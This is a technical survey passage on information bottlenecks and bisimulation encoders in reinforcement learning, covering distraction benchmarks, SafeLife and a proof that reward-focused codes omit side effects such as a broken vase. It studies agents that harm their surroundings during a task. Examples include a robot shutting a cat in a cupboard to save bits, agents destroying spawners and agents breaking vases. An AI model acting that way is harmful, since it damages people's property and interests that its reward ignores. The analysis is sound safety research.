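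Naftali Tishby and colleagues turned this measure into a training objective in 1999. In the form that Dave and Rueckert (2024), in *Denoised Predictive Imagination*, give it, the encoder should achieve

$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

Here $Y$ is the target the designer wants the code to predict, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each bit the code carries about the input. A detail stays in the code only if it improves the prediction of $Y$ by more than the penalty it adds. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) concludes that no representation is good in general, because the choice of target determines what the representation contains.

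Mutual information can't be computed exactly for camera images, so agents use an upper bound as the penalty. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the program samples the code from the resulting distribution, $\phi(z \mid x)$. A second distribution over codes, $m(z)$, does not depend on the image. The penalty is the average of $\log \phi(z \mid x) - \log m(z)$, which measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from $m(z)$. If the encoder outputs $m(z)$ for every image, the penalty is zero and the code carries no information about the image. The penalty grows as the code specifies a detail more precisely.

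### Robust Predictable Control

A camera on a car delivers millions of bits, but keeping to a lane takes only a few. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, start from this example and train an agent to earn as much reward as it can on a fixed budget of bits. Earlier methods had charged for each observation separately, using the same guess every time. Robust Predictable Control (RPC) learns a predictor that guesses the next code from the current code and action. The agent's reward at each step becomes

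$$\tilde r = r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \big[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t,a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the price per bit. The last term charges the agent for what it reads from the new observation, and the term before it refunds whatever the agent could have predicted.

In each round of training, the program draws stored steps from memory, computes how much information each one uses, and subtracts $\lambda$ times that amount from the reward. It then updates its estimate of future return, and after that updates the encoder, predictor and policy together. Finally, it raises $\lambda$ if the agent uses more information than its limit allows and lowers it if the agent uses less. The initial value of $\lambda$ is one millionth, so the penalty is very small early in training. The policy receives the code, while the network that estimates returns during training sees the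 full state.

Because the penalty for using bits is part of the reward, the agent can save bits by leaving details out of its code or by going where there is less to keep track of. On almost all of six simulated control tasks, RPC got higher returns than the other compression methods at the same number of bits. With 0.3 bits per observation on a walking task, it reached a return of 3,562. A bottleneck combined with a recurrent network, which has memory, reached 1,978, and the standard bottlenecks reached about 530. On a running task, the uncompressed policy used all 50 numbers of its code, while a policy limited to 10 bits used 10 and one limited to 0.3 bits used 2.

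The compressed policies were also more robust. When Eysenbach and colleagues withheld observations at random, RPC filled the gaps with its own predictions and kept more of its return than the alternatives did. In a test with a four-legged robot, small adversarial changes to the robot's state flipped over agents that used 3 bits or more, but not agents that used fewer. Compressed policies also did better when the researchers made the robot heavier or the ground more slippery. However, policies with few bits often got lower returns on the task they trained for, which the researchers think is probably unavoidable.

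One of their theorems considers an agent that stops observing its environment and acts on its predictions instead. If the agent normally uses an amount of information $C$ per episode, its expected return falls by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. The bound is informative only when $C$ is below 2, which is very little information for a whole episode, and it guarantees a small loss only when $C$ is far smaller. At $C = 0.02$, for example, the loss is at most a tenth of $R_{\max}$. An agent compressed that far could lose its camera and still earn almost as much reward, but it could not see whether it had knocked anything over.

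### When a fact is worth its price

For example, a delivery robot crosses a floor with wet patches. At each step, the patch ahead is wet or dry with equal probability, regardless of earlier patches, so encoding which it is takes 1 bit per step. Wet floor slows the wheels, and steering around it adds 0.02 reward per step. With a penalty of 0.01 per bit, encoding the floor's state gives the robot a net gain of 0.01 per step. If the penalty is above 0.02 per bit, training removes the floor's state from the code. At 0.03, keeping it would lose the robot 0.01 per step.

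The 0.02 includes only what the reward measures. If driving through the wet also leaves muddy tracks on somebody's carpet, the robot still stops looking once the penalty per bit exceeds 0.02. If the wet floor doesn't slow the wheels, looking adds no reward, so any penalty above zero makes the robot stop looking.

The code can also keep a fact only approximately. Suppose a quantity varies from step to step with a variance of 1, and the robot loses 0.1 reward for each unit of squared error in its estimate. For a normally distributed quantity, reducing the average squared error to $D$ takes $\tfrac12\log_2(1/D)$ bits. With a penalty of 0.01 reward per bit, the best code uses 1.9 bits. With a penalty of 0.1, it uses 0.24 bits, which gives only a rough estimate. Above a penalty of about 0.14, it uses no bits.

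Exact bisimulation has no such threshold. It separates two states if their rewards differ at all, now or later, although a trained encoder may miss a faint difference. A bottleneck drops faint differences by design, and RPC can drop even large ones if knowing about them wouldn't change what the agent should do. In the scene with the curtain, the weather affects the reward, so bisimulation keeps it. But the best action is the same in any weather, so RPC's policy doesn't need to encode it.

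Lasting facts are easier to keep when the agent isn't penalized for information the predictor can already predict. Suppose a vase has a 50% chance of breaking when the robot brushes past, and then stays broken in full view. Recording the break takes about 1 bit, which is penalized only once because the predictor then predicts a broken vase. If knowing about the break is worth 0.02 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total benefit is 2. The agent therefore keeps the fact until the penalty reaches 2 per bit, a hundred times the earlier threshold.

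If the action always breaks the vase, the break is predictable, so recording it adds almost nothing to the information penalty for a code that already includes the vase. When the vase has no effect on reward, the objective is then nearly the same whether or not the code keeps the vase, and whether it does may depend on chance in training. The bottleneck creates the strongest pressure to discard consequences that are both irrelevant to reward and hard to predict, as many accidents are.

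### RePo

RPC compresses what the policy reads. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, apply a bottleneck to a world model. They want codes that carry as much information as possible about the rewards of an episode and no more than a set amount about its images:

$$\max\; I(z_{1:T};\, r_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(z_{1:T};\, o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) < \epsilon.$$

Neither quantity can be computed directly, so the program trains on a substitute for each:

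$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\log q_r(r_t \mid z_t) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t,a_t,o_{t+1}) \,\big\|\, q_z(z_{t+1} \mid z_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is high when the code predicts the reward well. In the second term, $q_z$ predicts the next code before the new image arrives, and $p$ gives the code after it arrives. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the image changed the prediction. Suppose a television is on behind the robot. The model can't predict the next picture on the screen, so any trace of it in the code increases the divergence. Leaving the television out of the code avoids this increase without making the reward prediction worse.

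The program adjusts $\beta$ to keep the gap near the allowance $\epsilon$. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by starting with a loose bottleneck and tightening it gradually. Setting the allowance too low made the code lose information that the task needed and predict rewards badly, while setting it too high made the world model inaccurate. RPC subtracts an information penalty from the reward, but RePo doesn't. RePo's policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps to maximize reward alone, so the bottleneck affects what the agent represents without directly rewarding it for going to predictable places.

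RePo learned faster and scored higher than six earlier methods, including Dreamer and DBC, on six simulated-robot tasks with videos in the background. The researchers also tested it on a real wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random YouTube videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none, though each method had only two training runs.

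Later results are less favourable. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HRSSM, describes RePo as sensitive to its settings. It also compares the two methods on a benchmark with photographed rooms that RePo's developers built. RePo scored 83 on the cube task, compared with 284 for HRSSM, and 92 on the tap task, compared with 278.

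To see what the codes contained, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the camera image from them. The redrawn images showed the robot clearly and the background barely at all. They then added a scoreboard to the camera image showing the total reward so far, to check whether the codes would just copy the score. The redrawn images showed the robot's joints and no score, and the average return was about the same with the scoreboard (873) as without it (869).

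The researchers meant this as a check against a shortcut, but the scoreboard has the structure of a side effect, because the agent's behaviour changes the score and the score doesn't affect later rewards. The representation apparently left the score out. This evidence comes from a visual check on one task, and the score was also redundant, since the robot's movements already predict the reward. It is still more direct evidence about side effects than a background video can give, because the agent doesn't affect the video.

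Zhu and colleagues introduce RePo as a way to neglect what the agent can't influence, but their formal definition of irrelevant variation is broader. They split the state into a part that determines the reward and its own future, and a remainder that affects neither. The first part can influence the remainder. Their examples of the remainder are shadows and brightness, which "evolve dynamically in response to actions and changes in state". The bird that flees from the curtain also fits this definition.

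The paper acknowledges one drawback: the world model captures only what matters for its task. It suggests training the model to predict several rewards at once. Training would then favor a code that keeps whatever any of those rewards depended on, including the bird if one of them did.

### Changing the target

When the target is reward, encoding the bird can use bits but never adds information about the target. Other targets can make the bird worth keeping. Dave and Rueckert train a code to retain little about past images and as much as possible about future ones. When they reconstruct images from the code, the robot is sharp and the background video is blurred, even though reward isn't the target. They attribute this to the code preserving what is predictable. A broken vase that stays in view is a predictable part of every later image, so this target gives the encoder a reason to keep it,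 though perhaps a weak one if the vase fills only a few pixels.

Models that predict the next image sometimes keep the background sharp. *Segment to Focus* (2026) studies models whose code describes what happened between one frame and the next. When such a model is trained to reproduce the whole next frame, it redraws the background video almost perfectly, so its code must carry that video. When the training loss counts only the pixels inside a mask, the robot stays sharp and everything outside the mask turns into a vague texture. A vase outside the mask would presumably blur too.

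Freed and colleagues kept the VIBES architecture, including its bottleneck, but trained the code to reconstruct the image as well as predict the reward. The average return on the distraction tasks fell from 701 to 417, although the return on one walking task rose from 574 to 639. Returns don't directly show what the codes held, but these results fit the idea that the training target determines how an encoder uses its limited space.

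The code in VIBES can hold more than the word "bottleneck" suggests. VIBES adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 50 numbers whose squares sum to 1. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, this code can carry up to $25\log_2(1+200)$, or about 191 bits per frame. Recording whether a vase is intact or broken would take 1 bit. RPC, at 0.3 bits per observation, is under far more pressure to leave it out. If VIBES loses such details, it is more because nothing in its training requires them than because the code lacks room.

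Two other methods show how much bottlenecks can differ in the information they preserve and the information they penalize. *DRIBO* (Fan and Li, 2021) makes two randomly altered copies of each image, usually by cropping, and trains the code to keep what the copies share. Anything visible in both counts as relevant, so in principle the code can keep a vase whether or not it affects reward. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) penalizes the policy for using information about its goal, such as where a target lies, without compressing its view of its surroundings. The agent learns habits that serve many goals and consults the goal only at junctions where it matters.

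In the newest robot policies, the target is often an action. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) tests two bottlenecks on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Limiting the policy to a small number of visual tokens, chosen to suit the instruction, raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. The usual penalty on bits lowered success. When such a policy learns from human demonstrations, its target can reflect some of the demonstrators' care. If people steered round a vase, the policy needs information about the vase to predict their movements, even if no reward depends on it. Once the vase is broken and out of the way, the policy may no longer need that information.

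A method called AC-State trains its bottleneck to predict the agent's action from its effects, which favors codes that keep some of what the agent changes. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses no reward and tries to remove only what the agent can't control.

### Do predictable agents disturb less?

RPC penalizes agents for surprises, so they might be expected to leave their surroundings alone. Two driving simulations give some support. In one, the car could overtake by using the oncoming lane, and it passed fewer cars as Eysenbach and colleagues allowed it fewer bits. In the other, the car had to stay in its lane, and the reward was designed to encourage aggressive driving. The car needed more bits whenever another vehicle was within 15 metres, and the compressed policy avoided this by keeping more than 30 metres back. Overtaking and tailgating require close attention, which uses more bits, so the agent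 did less of both.

But the saving comes only from things the agent has to watch. Ignoring a bird that never affects the reward incurs no penalty, so a preference for predictability gives the agent no reason to avoid harming it. When the agent does have to watch something, removing it can lose less reward than avoiding it. Suppose a cat wanders about in a robot's path, collisions lose a lot of reward, and dodging the cat takes 2 bits of information per step. With a penalty of 0.02 per bit and a discount factor of 0.99, watching the cat loses 4 units of reward in total. If shutting the cat in a cupboard takes 1 unit's worth of time, the robot ends up 3 units better off by doing so. Without the information penalty, it could have kept dodging the cat without losing any reward.

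The driving tests couldn't reveal this kind of behaviour, because the car could save bits by keeping away from traffic. Neither the RPC paper nor the RePo paper measures side effects. According to the RPC paper's appendix, the agent at first often crashed into other cars in the overtaking task, so the researchers added a penalty of 50 for each crash.

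## What do the distraction benchmarks count as success?

Researchers judge methods such as DBC, RePo and VIBES mainly by the return an agent earns while something irrelevant moves in the image. At first, each group used its own distractions, so results were hard to compare. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common test, and researchers still report scores on it in 2026.

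### The Distracting Control Suite

The suite modifies six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as catching a ball in a cup and making a two-legged robot walk. In the original tasks, the camera view, lighting and background stay constant. Everything that changes in the image is therefore relevant to the task, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent can ignore irrelevant changes. Stone and colleagues added three distractions without changing the physics or the reward. The camera drifts around the scene, the colours of all objects change, and a natural video plays in the background, reversing at its end to avoid cuts. The distractions change only between episodes in the static version, and from frame to frame in the dynamic version.

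A number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the distractions. The "easy" benchmark uses 0.1, which lets the camera swing by up to 9 degrees and each colour channel shift by up to a tenth of its range. It also uses four videos. The "medium" benchmark doubles all of these values.

The highest possible return on each task is 1,000. In 2021, the best method on the dynamic version was QT-Opt+RAD, a value-learning algorithm trained on randomly cropped images. It averaged 820 without distractions, 343 on dynamic easy and 103 on dynamic medium. Stone and colleagues also turned the camera backwards to find out how much an agent could score without seeing anything useful. On dynamic medium, the methods that could see the robot barely did better than this blind baseline.

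Together, the distractions lowered the score more than would be expected from their separate effects. At medium strength, QT-Opt+RAD kept 52% of its distraction-free score when only the camera moved, 91% when only the colours changed and 83% when only the background changed. With all three, it would have kept 39% if the effects were independent, but it actually kept 13%.

Scores on the easy setting have risen a long way since then. Freed and colleagues compare VIBES directly with the figure of 343:

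| Task | QT-Opt+RAD, no distractions | QT-Opt+RAD, dynamic easy | VIBES, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch ball in cup | 968 | 490 | 844 |
| Swing up pole | 843 | 467 | 696 |
| Run (cheetah) | 538 | 170 | 489 |
| Spin object with finger | 953 | 393 | 670 |
| Reach target | 969 | 428 | 930 |
| Walk | 648 | 109 | 574 |
| Average | 820 | 343 | 701 |

By this measure, VIBES recovers about three quarters of the performance that QT-Opt+RAD loses to distractions. The remaining gap is largest on the finger task.

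DBC's average of 68 in the same comparison is not mainly due to the difficulty of the tasks. In *PAMD*, Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) ran ordinary DBC on plain backgrounds and got a return of 696 on the pole task after 200,000 steps, whereas Freed and colleagues got 119 with distractions after 500,000. PAMD replaces DBC's fixed formula for the distance between two codes with a learned one. This raised the return on the plain running task from 350 to 524, and the PAMD agent also clearly outperformed DBC in one test with natural videos.

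Another widely used test, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, trains agents on plain images and then tests them with distractions added. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report results for T2RD, their method, which splits the representation into task-relevant and task-irrelevant parts. Only the first is given to the policy. Averaged over five tasks, T2RD scores 924 with altered colours, 900 with easy videos and 703 with hard ones. DrQ, an early method based on shifting the training images, averages 129 on the hard videos. T2RD has the best score on 9 of the 15 combinations of task and setting, but SGQN, an older method that learns a mask to exclude irrelevant pixels, has a higher average on the hard videos, at 748.

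Two scores on "the Distracting Control Suite" may not measure the same thing. *TaskSense* (2026) uses that name for a version that shows a random video frame at every step but doesn't change the camera or the colours. It therefore omits camera movement, the distraction that reduced QT-Opt+RAD's performance most at medium strength.

### Why robots need to pass such tests

The designers of these benchmarks have good reason to want agents that can handle visual changes. A robot in a home or a warehouse meets new lighting, viewpoints and backgrounds every day, and an agent trained on a fixed scene can be very fragile. Stone and colleagues took agents trained without distractions and introduced each kind of distraction separately. The best agents lost half their score when the camera setting reached 0.2, and also when a video blended over the usual background made up less than a tenth of the mixture.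 A robot arm that fails because someone has hung up a picture is useless and may be dangerous, since nobody can predict what it will do instead.

Researchers test robot policies for the same weakness. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) describes training policies from demonstrations under normal lighting, then testing them with an extra bulb, with dimmed lights, and with a red book and a colourful toy tower added to the work area.

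The problem is worse for bodies that are harder to control. In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to imitate recorded expert behaviour. When the task was to make a simulated humanoid walk, an agent given the robot's true physical measurements reached a return of 780. An agent working from images reached 587 on plain backgrounds but only 82 with moving distractions.

### Noise that the agent cannot influence

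Stone and colleagues treat distractions as part of the problem an agent must solve. By their definition, the agent "cannot affect these distractions", which rules out side effects. It also cannot generate more distractions for practice and must cope with them during the test.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, built a mathematical model on the same condition, called the exogenous block MDP. In their example, an agent walks along a path beside a pond. Its camera shows where it is on the path, but also ducks, ripples and changes in the sunlight. The model divides the hidden state into an endogenous part $s$, which contains whatever the agent can influence, and an exogenous part $\xi$. The two parts start independently and evolve separately:

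$$\mu(s,\xi)=\mu(s)\,\mu_\xi(\xi), \qquad P(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,P_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

$\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The action $a$ appears only in the factor for $s$, so the agent can't change the ducks, and the ducks can't change where the agent goes. "Block" refers to a further assumption that no two hidden states produce the same image, so a perfect encoder could recover both parts. The formal definition lets the reward depend on the whole image, but Efroni and colleagues add in words that the exogenous part doesn't affect the task, which amounts to requiring $r = r(s,a)$.

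In this model, an agent that ignores the ducks has far fewer states to explore. Suppose the path has 20 positions and five ducks, each in one of ten places. There are then $20 \times 10^5$, or two million, hidden states, but only 20 values of $s$. Efroni and colleagues show that an earlier exploration algorithm can treat every arrangement of the ducks as a new place to explore. The amount of data their own algorithm needs grows with the number of endogenous states and does not depend directly on the number of exogenous ones. Their guarantee requires the endogenous part to behave almost deterministically.

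They describe the ducks as "typically unaffected by the agent's actions". If a duck flies off when the agent approaches, the next $\xi$ depends on $s$ and the equation no longer holds. In an exogenous block MDP, the duck then has to be part of $s$, even if the agent only wants to reach the end of the path, so the model gives no reason to ignore it. An encoder that recovers all of $s$ keeps the duck, while an ideal bisimulation encoder drops the duck if it never affects the reward.

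### Two encoders with the same score

A distraction benchmark doesn't distinguish an encoder that drops only exogenous information from one that drops everything irrelevant to reward. We can divide the endogenous state into $s = (x,u)$, where $x$ is reward-relevant and $u$ is not. The first encoder then produces the code $(x,u)$, and the second produces $x$. A vase that the robot can break but that never affects its reward belongs in $u$.

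If the benchmark has no vase, $u$ has the same value in every frame, and the first encoder's code is $x$ with a constant attached. Any policy that uses one code has an exact counterpart that uses the other, so both encoders allow the same returns on every task and at every strength of distraction. Running more episodes would not reveal a difference between them. But in a room with a vase, only the first encoder's code would change when the vase broke.

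To fix this, the benchmark would need both a vase in the scene and a separate score for what happened to it. If the vase were added but the score were still the return, keeping $u$ would not raise the score and might slow learning.

DMC-VB comes closer to testing the codes themselves. It contains recorded episodes from three movement tasks and seven mazes, with a million steps in each dataset. The movement tasks use the three distractions of the Distracting Control Suite, with computer-generated scenes of falling objects in the background. The mazes vary the textures and colours of floors and walls. Ortiz and colleagues state that all their environments fit the exogenous block MDP. In the movement tasks, the camera position, the background and the robot's colour are exogenous.

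After training, Ortiz and colleagues froze each encoder and trained two more networks on its code, one to reconstruct the image and the other to recover the robot's true physical measurements. On the movement tasks with distractions, the encoders that gave the best policies also gave the most accurate measurements and the worst reconstructions. They conclude that good codes capture only what control requires. That is a fair conclusion for these scenes, but the measurements cover only the robot's own body. If the robot could knock over an object, a code that omitted the object could still do well on this test, because the measurements would be accurate and a poor reconstruction would look like successful filtering.

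Their description of robot arms shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of irrelevance. They count the gripper and the objects it can interact with as endogenous, and the background and "other control-irrelevant objects" as exogenous. A vase beside the gripper fits both descriptions, because the arm can knock it over but the task doesn't need it.

Newer suites are harder for an encoder, mostly because they add more types of exogenous change. *VIGOR* (2026) uses seven types of distraction, including changes to the colours of the robot, background and light, changes to the camera position, and background videos that also cover the ground at the hard level. *StarWM* (2026) tests predictable background motion with sequential videos, which it describes as "uncontrollable" and "action-independent".

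A few of the details treated as irrelevant do depend on what the robot does. A robot's shadow moves when the robot does, but the T2RD paper gives it as an example of something a good representation should leave out, because it is irrelevant to controlling the robot. A walking robot also controls how far it walks, but the reward depends on its speed, and the measurements in DMC-VB record its height and not its position along the track. Leaving these details out does no harm, because nobody minds where a shadow falls or how far a simulated robot has walked.

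*CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, includes distractions that the agent triggers. In two of its grid worlds, the floor in the agent's view takes on new random colours whenever the agent uses the "drop" action, which does nothing for the task. The agent controls when the colours change but not what they change to. An agent that seeks surprises can get stuck producing new images this way instead of exploring. Like a side effect, the colour change is caused by the agent and irrelevant to the reward, but the test treats it as noise that the agent should learn not to pursue.

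The toy tower in the robot-policy test serves as a distractor, but the same experiment could also test for side effects. The tower stands within the robot's work area, so the arm might knock it over. Researchers could record whether it was still standing at the end of each trial and report that next to the success rate.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a benchmark from research on side effects, already scores changes that the reward leaves out. It is a grid world built on Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing live cells next to it. It earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue goal area, one point for each red cell it removes and one point for reaching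 the exit.

Many boards also contain green patterns, which have no effect on the reward. They often lie next to the patterns the agent has to work on, and they are easy to destroy. Wainwright and Eckersley insist on keeping the green cells neutral because a direct penalty for disturbing them would only teach the agent to avoid the one side effect that the test measures. For the same reason, they want developers to use the side-effect score for testing but never for training.

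The score compares the board with what would have happened without the agent. A single comparison would be unreliable on boards where patterns keep changing, so the program uses averages:

1. It runs a copy of the starting board, without the agent, for as long as the episode lasted, and then samples 1,000 later states.
2. It samples 1,000 states in the same way from the board that the agent left behind.
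3. For each position, it calculates how often a green cell was there in each set of samples.
4. It measures the earth mover's distance between the two resulting maps.

A perfectly safe agent scores zero. Moving one cell's worth of green $n$ grid steps incurs a penalty of $\tanh(n/5)$, which is about 0.20 for one step, 0.76 for five, and never more than 1. A green cell that appears or disappears altogether incurs a penalty of 1.

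For example, a square of four green cells is stable because each cell has three live neighbours. If the agent removes one cell and walks away, the gap has exactly three live neighbours, so the cell grows back and the score is essentially zero. If the agent removes two cells, the other two have only one live neighbour each, so they die too and the score is 4. The measure thus counts damage that happens after the agent has gone, but does not count damage that repairs itself.

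One of the benchmark's tests uses this difference. The agent has to find the exit on a board with fragile green patterns and random yellow patterns that soon re-form after a disturbance. A careful agent would walk through the yellow patterns, but the green route is much easier, so an agent that maximizes reward tends to take it.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents on reward alone, and the agents became competent within two million steps. Early in training, side effects fell by 30–50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents kept getting better at the task but no safer. A benchmark scored only by return would show the agents improving, but not that their side effects had stopped falling.

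A simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting board helped somewhat on still boards, although safety remained poor. It worked badly on boards with "spawners", which produce new cells at random, because it also penalized the agent for changes the agent hadn't caused. An agent with this penalty would destroy the spawners to stop them from creating new patterns. Attainable utility preservation has since done better on SafeLife.

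SafeLife scores an agent's behaviour from the true board, so a ruined pattern affects the score whatever the agent's encoder retains. But a bad score doesn't show whether the encoder lost the green cells or kept them and the agent walked through them anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the damage partly to clumsiness but mainly to rewards that give the agents no reason to be careful.

Green cells can sometimes affect reward indirectly. A green cell beside a blue goal area counts as a neighbour when the program decides which cells live, so it can affect how many points the agent earns. Training an encoder for reward therefore favours keeping information about that cell, but not about an isolated green pattern in a far corner. To test whether learning to ignore distractions makes agents more destructive, researchers could put moving backgrounds behind SafeLife's boards, train encoders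 with and without pressure to ignore them, and compare how much the agents damage green patterns near goals and isolated ones.

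## When does ignoring reward-irrelevant change hide something the agent did?

An agent can destroy an isolated green pattern in a corner of a SafeLife board without changing how many points it can earn. Only an experiment can show whether a particular trained encoder records the damage, but we can prove that an ideal encoder, which reproduces the bisimulation metric exactly, does not. Its code stays the same, so any side-effect penalty computed from the code misses the damage. Relaxing the proof's assumptions one at a time shows which kinds of damage would change the code.

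### A proof that the code stays the same

Suppose each image shows the whole state, and write the state as a pair $(x,u)$, where $x$ is everything that affects present or future reward and $u$ is everything else. The proof assumes that neither the reward $r(x,a)$ nor the probability $P(x' \mid x,a)$ of the next $x$ depends on $u$. The next $u$ can depend in any way on $x$, the current $u$ and the action, so $u$ can include a vase that the agent breaks as well as a video that plays whatever the agent does.

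The claim is that for any $x$ and any two values $u$ and $\tilde u$,

$$d\big((x,u),(x,\tilde u)\big)=0.$$

To prove it, compute the metric in rounds, starting from $d_0 = 0$ everywhere:

$$d_{n+1}\big((x,u),(x,\tilde u)\big)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|r(x,a)-r(x,a)\big| + c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid x,u,a),\,P(\cdot\mid x,\tilde u,a);\,d_n\big)\Big].$$

Any two states with the same $x$ are at distance zero when $n=0$. Assume this still holds after $n$ rounds. In the next round, the reward term is zero because both states earn $r(x,a)$. For the second term, we can move the earth by drawing a single $x'$ for both states, then drawing the next $u$ separately for each. This plan is valid because $x'$ has the same distribution from both states. It takes no work because it only moves earth between states with the same $x'$, which are at distance zero by assumption. $W_1$ is the least work of any plan,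 so it is zero. The same holds for every action, so the maximum is zero, and the states stay at distance zero in every round and in the limit.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, give essentially this proof for the exogenous block MDP, where $u$ is noise that evolves on its own. But the proof doesn't use that restriction. It only requires the two states to share the next $x$, so the agent can change $u$ in any way. The proof that the representation omits a background video therefore also shows that it omits a vase the robot has just broken.

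An exact encoder places two codes as far apart as the states they stand for, so states at distance zero get the same code. If two episodes have the same actions and the same sequence of $x$'s, but the vase ends up broken in one and intact in the other, the encoder produces the same codes at every step. Any penalty computed from the codes is therefore the same in both episodes, whether it uses the latest code, the whole history or a prediction of later codes.

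The codes may still show where the robot went, since its position usually affects reward. Someone who knew where the vase had stood could work out from the codes that the robot walked through it. But the codes don't include the vase's location, so they would be the same if somebody had moved the vase the day before.

The result also depends on the encoder grouping states as coarsely as the metric does. VIBES, the method of Freed and colleagues, is not guaranteed to find the coarsest grouping, so its representation may still include information about the vase.

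### What happens to the penalties

Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation have the same general form. Both add up differences in value between the current state and the baseline, where the value is the reachability of a state in the first method and the return on an auxiliary reward in the second.

When a penalty works from codes, the states to reach become codes, and each auxiliary reward becomes a function of the code. The code depends only on $x$, so we can write such a reward as $g(x)$. The best return the agent could earn on it follows from

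$$V_{n+1}(x,u)=\max_a\Big[g(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,V_n(x')\Big],$$

starting from $V_0=0$. Nothing on the right depends on $u$, so no round brings it in. The value is the same whether the vase is intact or broken, and so is every difference that the penalty adds up. Using more auxiliary rewards does not help, because a thousand random functions of the code all leave out the vase.

In the scene with the curtain and the bird, relative reachability gave a penalty of 1/4, all of it due to the bird. The penalty is zero when computed from codes, because the only two codes are open and shut, and the agent can still reach both after opening the curtain. If travel time counts and each step reduces reachability by a tenth, the penalty rises to 0.05, because getting back to "shut" now takes a step. This penalizes the agent for opening the curtain, which the person wanted, but still not for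 the bird.

Simulating the future to catch delayed damage makes no difference if the simulated states pass through the same encoder.

The future-tasks bonus has the same weakness. In their paper on the method, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a later request to put flowers in the vase, which the agent cannot fulfil if it has broken the vase. A future task defined on codes cannot refer to the vase, so breaking it does not reduce the bonus. The bonus also gives full weight to the state in which the current task ends. If the episode stops there, no further reward is possible, so the exact metric puts all final states at distance zero from each other and they share one code. The final bonus is then the same however the agent leaves the room, even if it has changed variables that affected reward earlier in the episode.

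These methods work in small worlds when they are given the true state. In a gridworld with a vase on the shortest path, an agent with no auxiliary reward broke the vase in every episode, and an agent with the exact future-tasks bonus never did. When Krakovna and colleagues estimated the bonus with a small neural network, the agent broke the vase an average of 0.12 times per episode. That network also compressed each state, to five numbers. But it learned those numbers by estimating the distance to various goal states, which specified the vase's condition, so training favored keeping information about the vase.

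### The vase room

A small example shows how the choice of input changes what a robot does. A room has two rows of three cells. The robot starts at one end of the front row, the goal is at the other end, and a vase stands between them. The straight route takes two steps and breaks the vase on the first, while the route through the back row takes four. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.9, and the vase does not slow the robot down. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5.

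Relative reachability can produce a penalty of this size. The room has 11 states: five with the vase intact, since the robot can't then be in the vase's cell, and six with it broken. Breaking the vase puts the first five out of reach, so $d_{RR}$ is 5/11, and a price $\lambda$ of 1.1 turns this into 0.5. (This count ignores travel time and treats the goal as a cell the robot could leave again. It also compares each step with doing nothing, so the robot pays for the vase only once.)

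The reward for arriving on the second step is worth 0.9 at the start, and the reward for arriving on the fourth is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

| Penalty computed from | Through the vase | Around the vase | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.729 | Around |
| Exact codes | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.729 | Through |

The exact codes record only the robot's cell, not the vase. The robot can still reach every cell after the vase breaks, so the penalty is zero.

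When the penalty is computed on the full state, any penalty above 0.171 makes the robot go around the vases. No value of $\lambda$ does this when the penalty is computed on codes, because $\lambda$ multiplies zero. A designer who noticed the broken vases and raised $\lambda$ would only make the robot more reluctant to change things that do affect its reward.

### Changes that affect reward late or only slightly

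If the condition of the vase can affect reward at some time, under some sequence of actions, the exact metric separates the intact state from the broken one. Even a small effect is enough. Suppose pushing through an intact vase delays the robot by one step. The best return from the start is then 0.81 with the vase intact and 0.9 with it already broken. Because the states differ in value, they must have different codes, and a penalty computed from exact codes can detect the break.

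The box in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a solid obstacle of this kind. Its position affects which moves the agent can make and when the agent can reach the goal, so an exact code would normally record that the box is stuck in a corner. A test built around solid obstacles could make code-based penalties look more reliable than they would be for a bird or a vase out of the robot's way.

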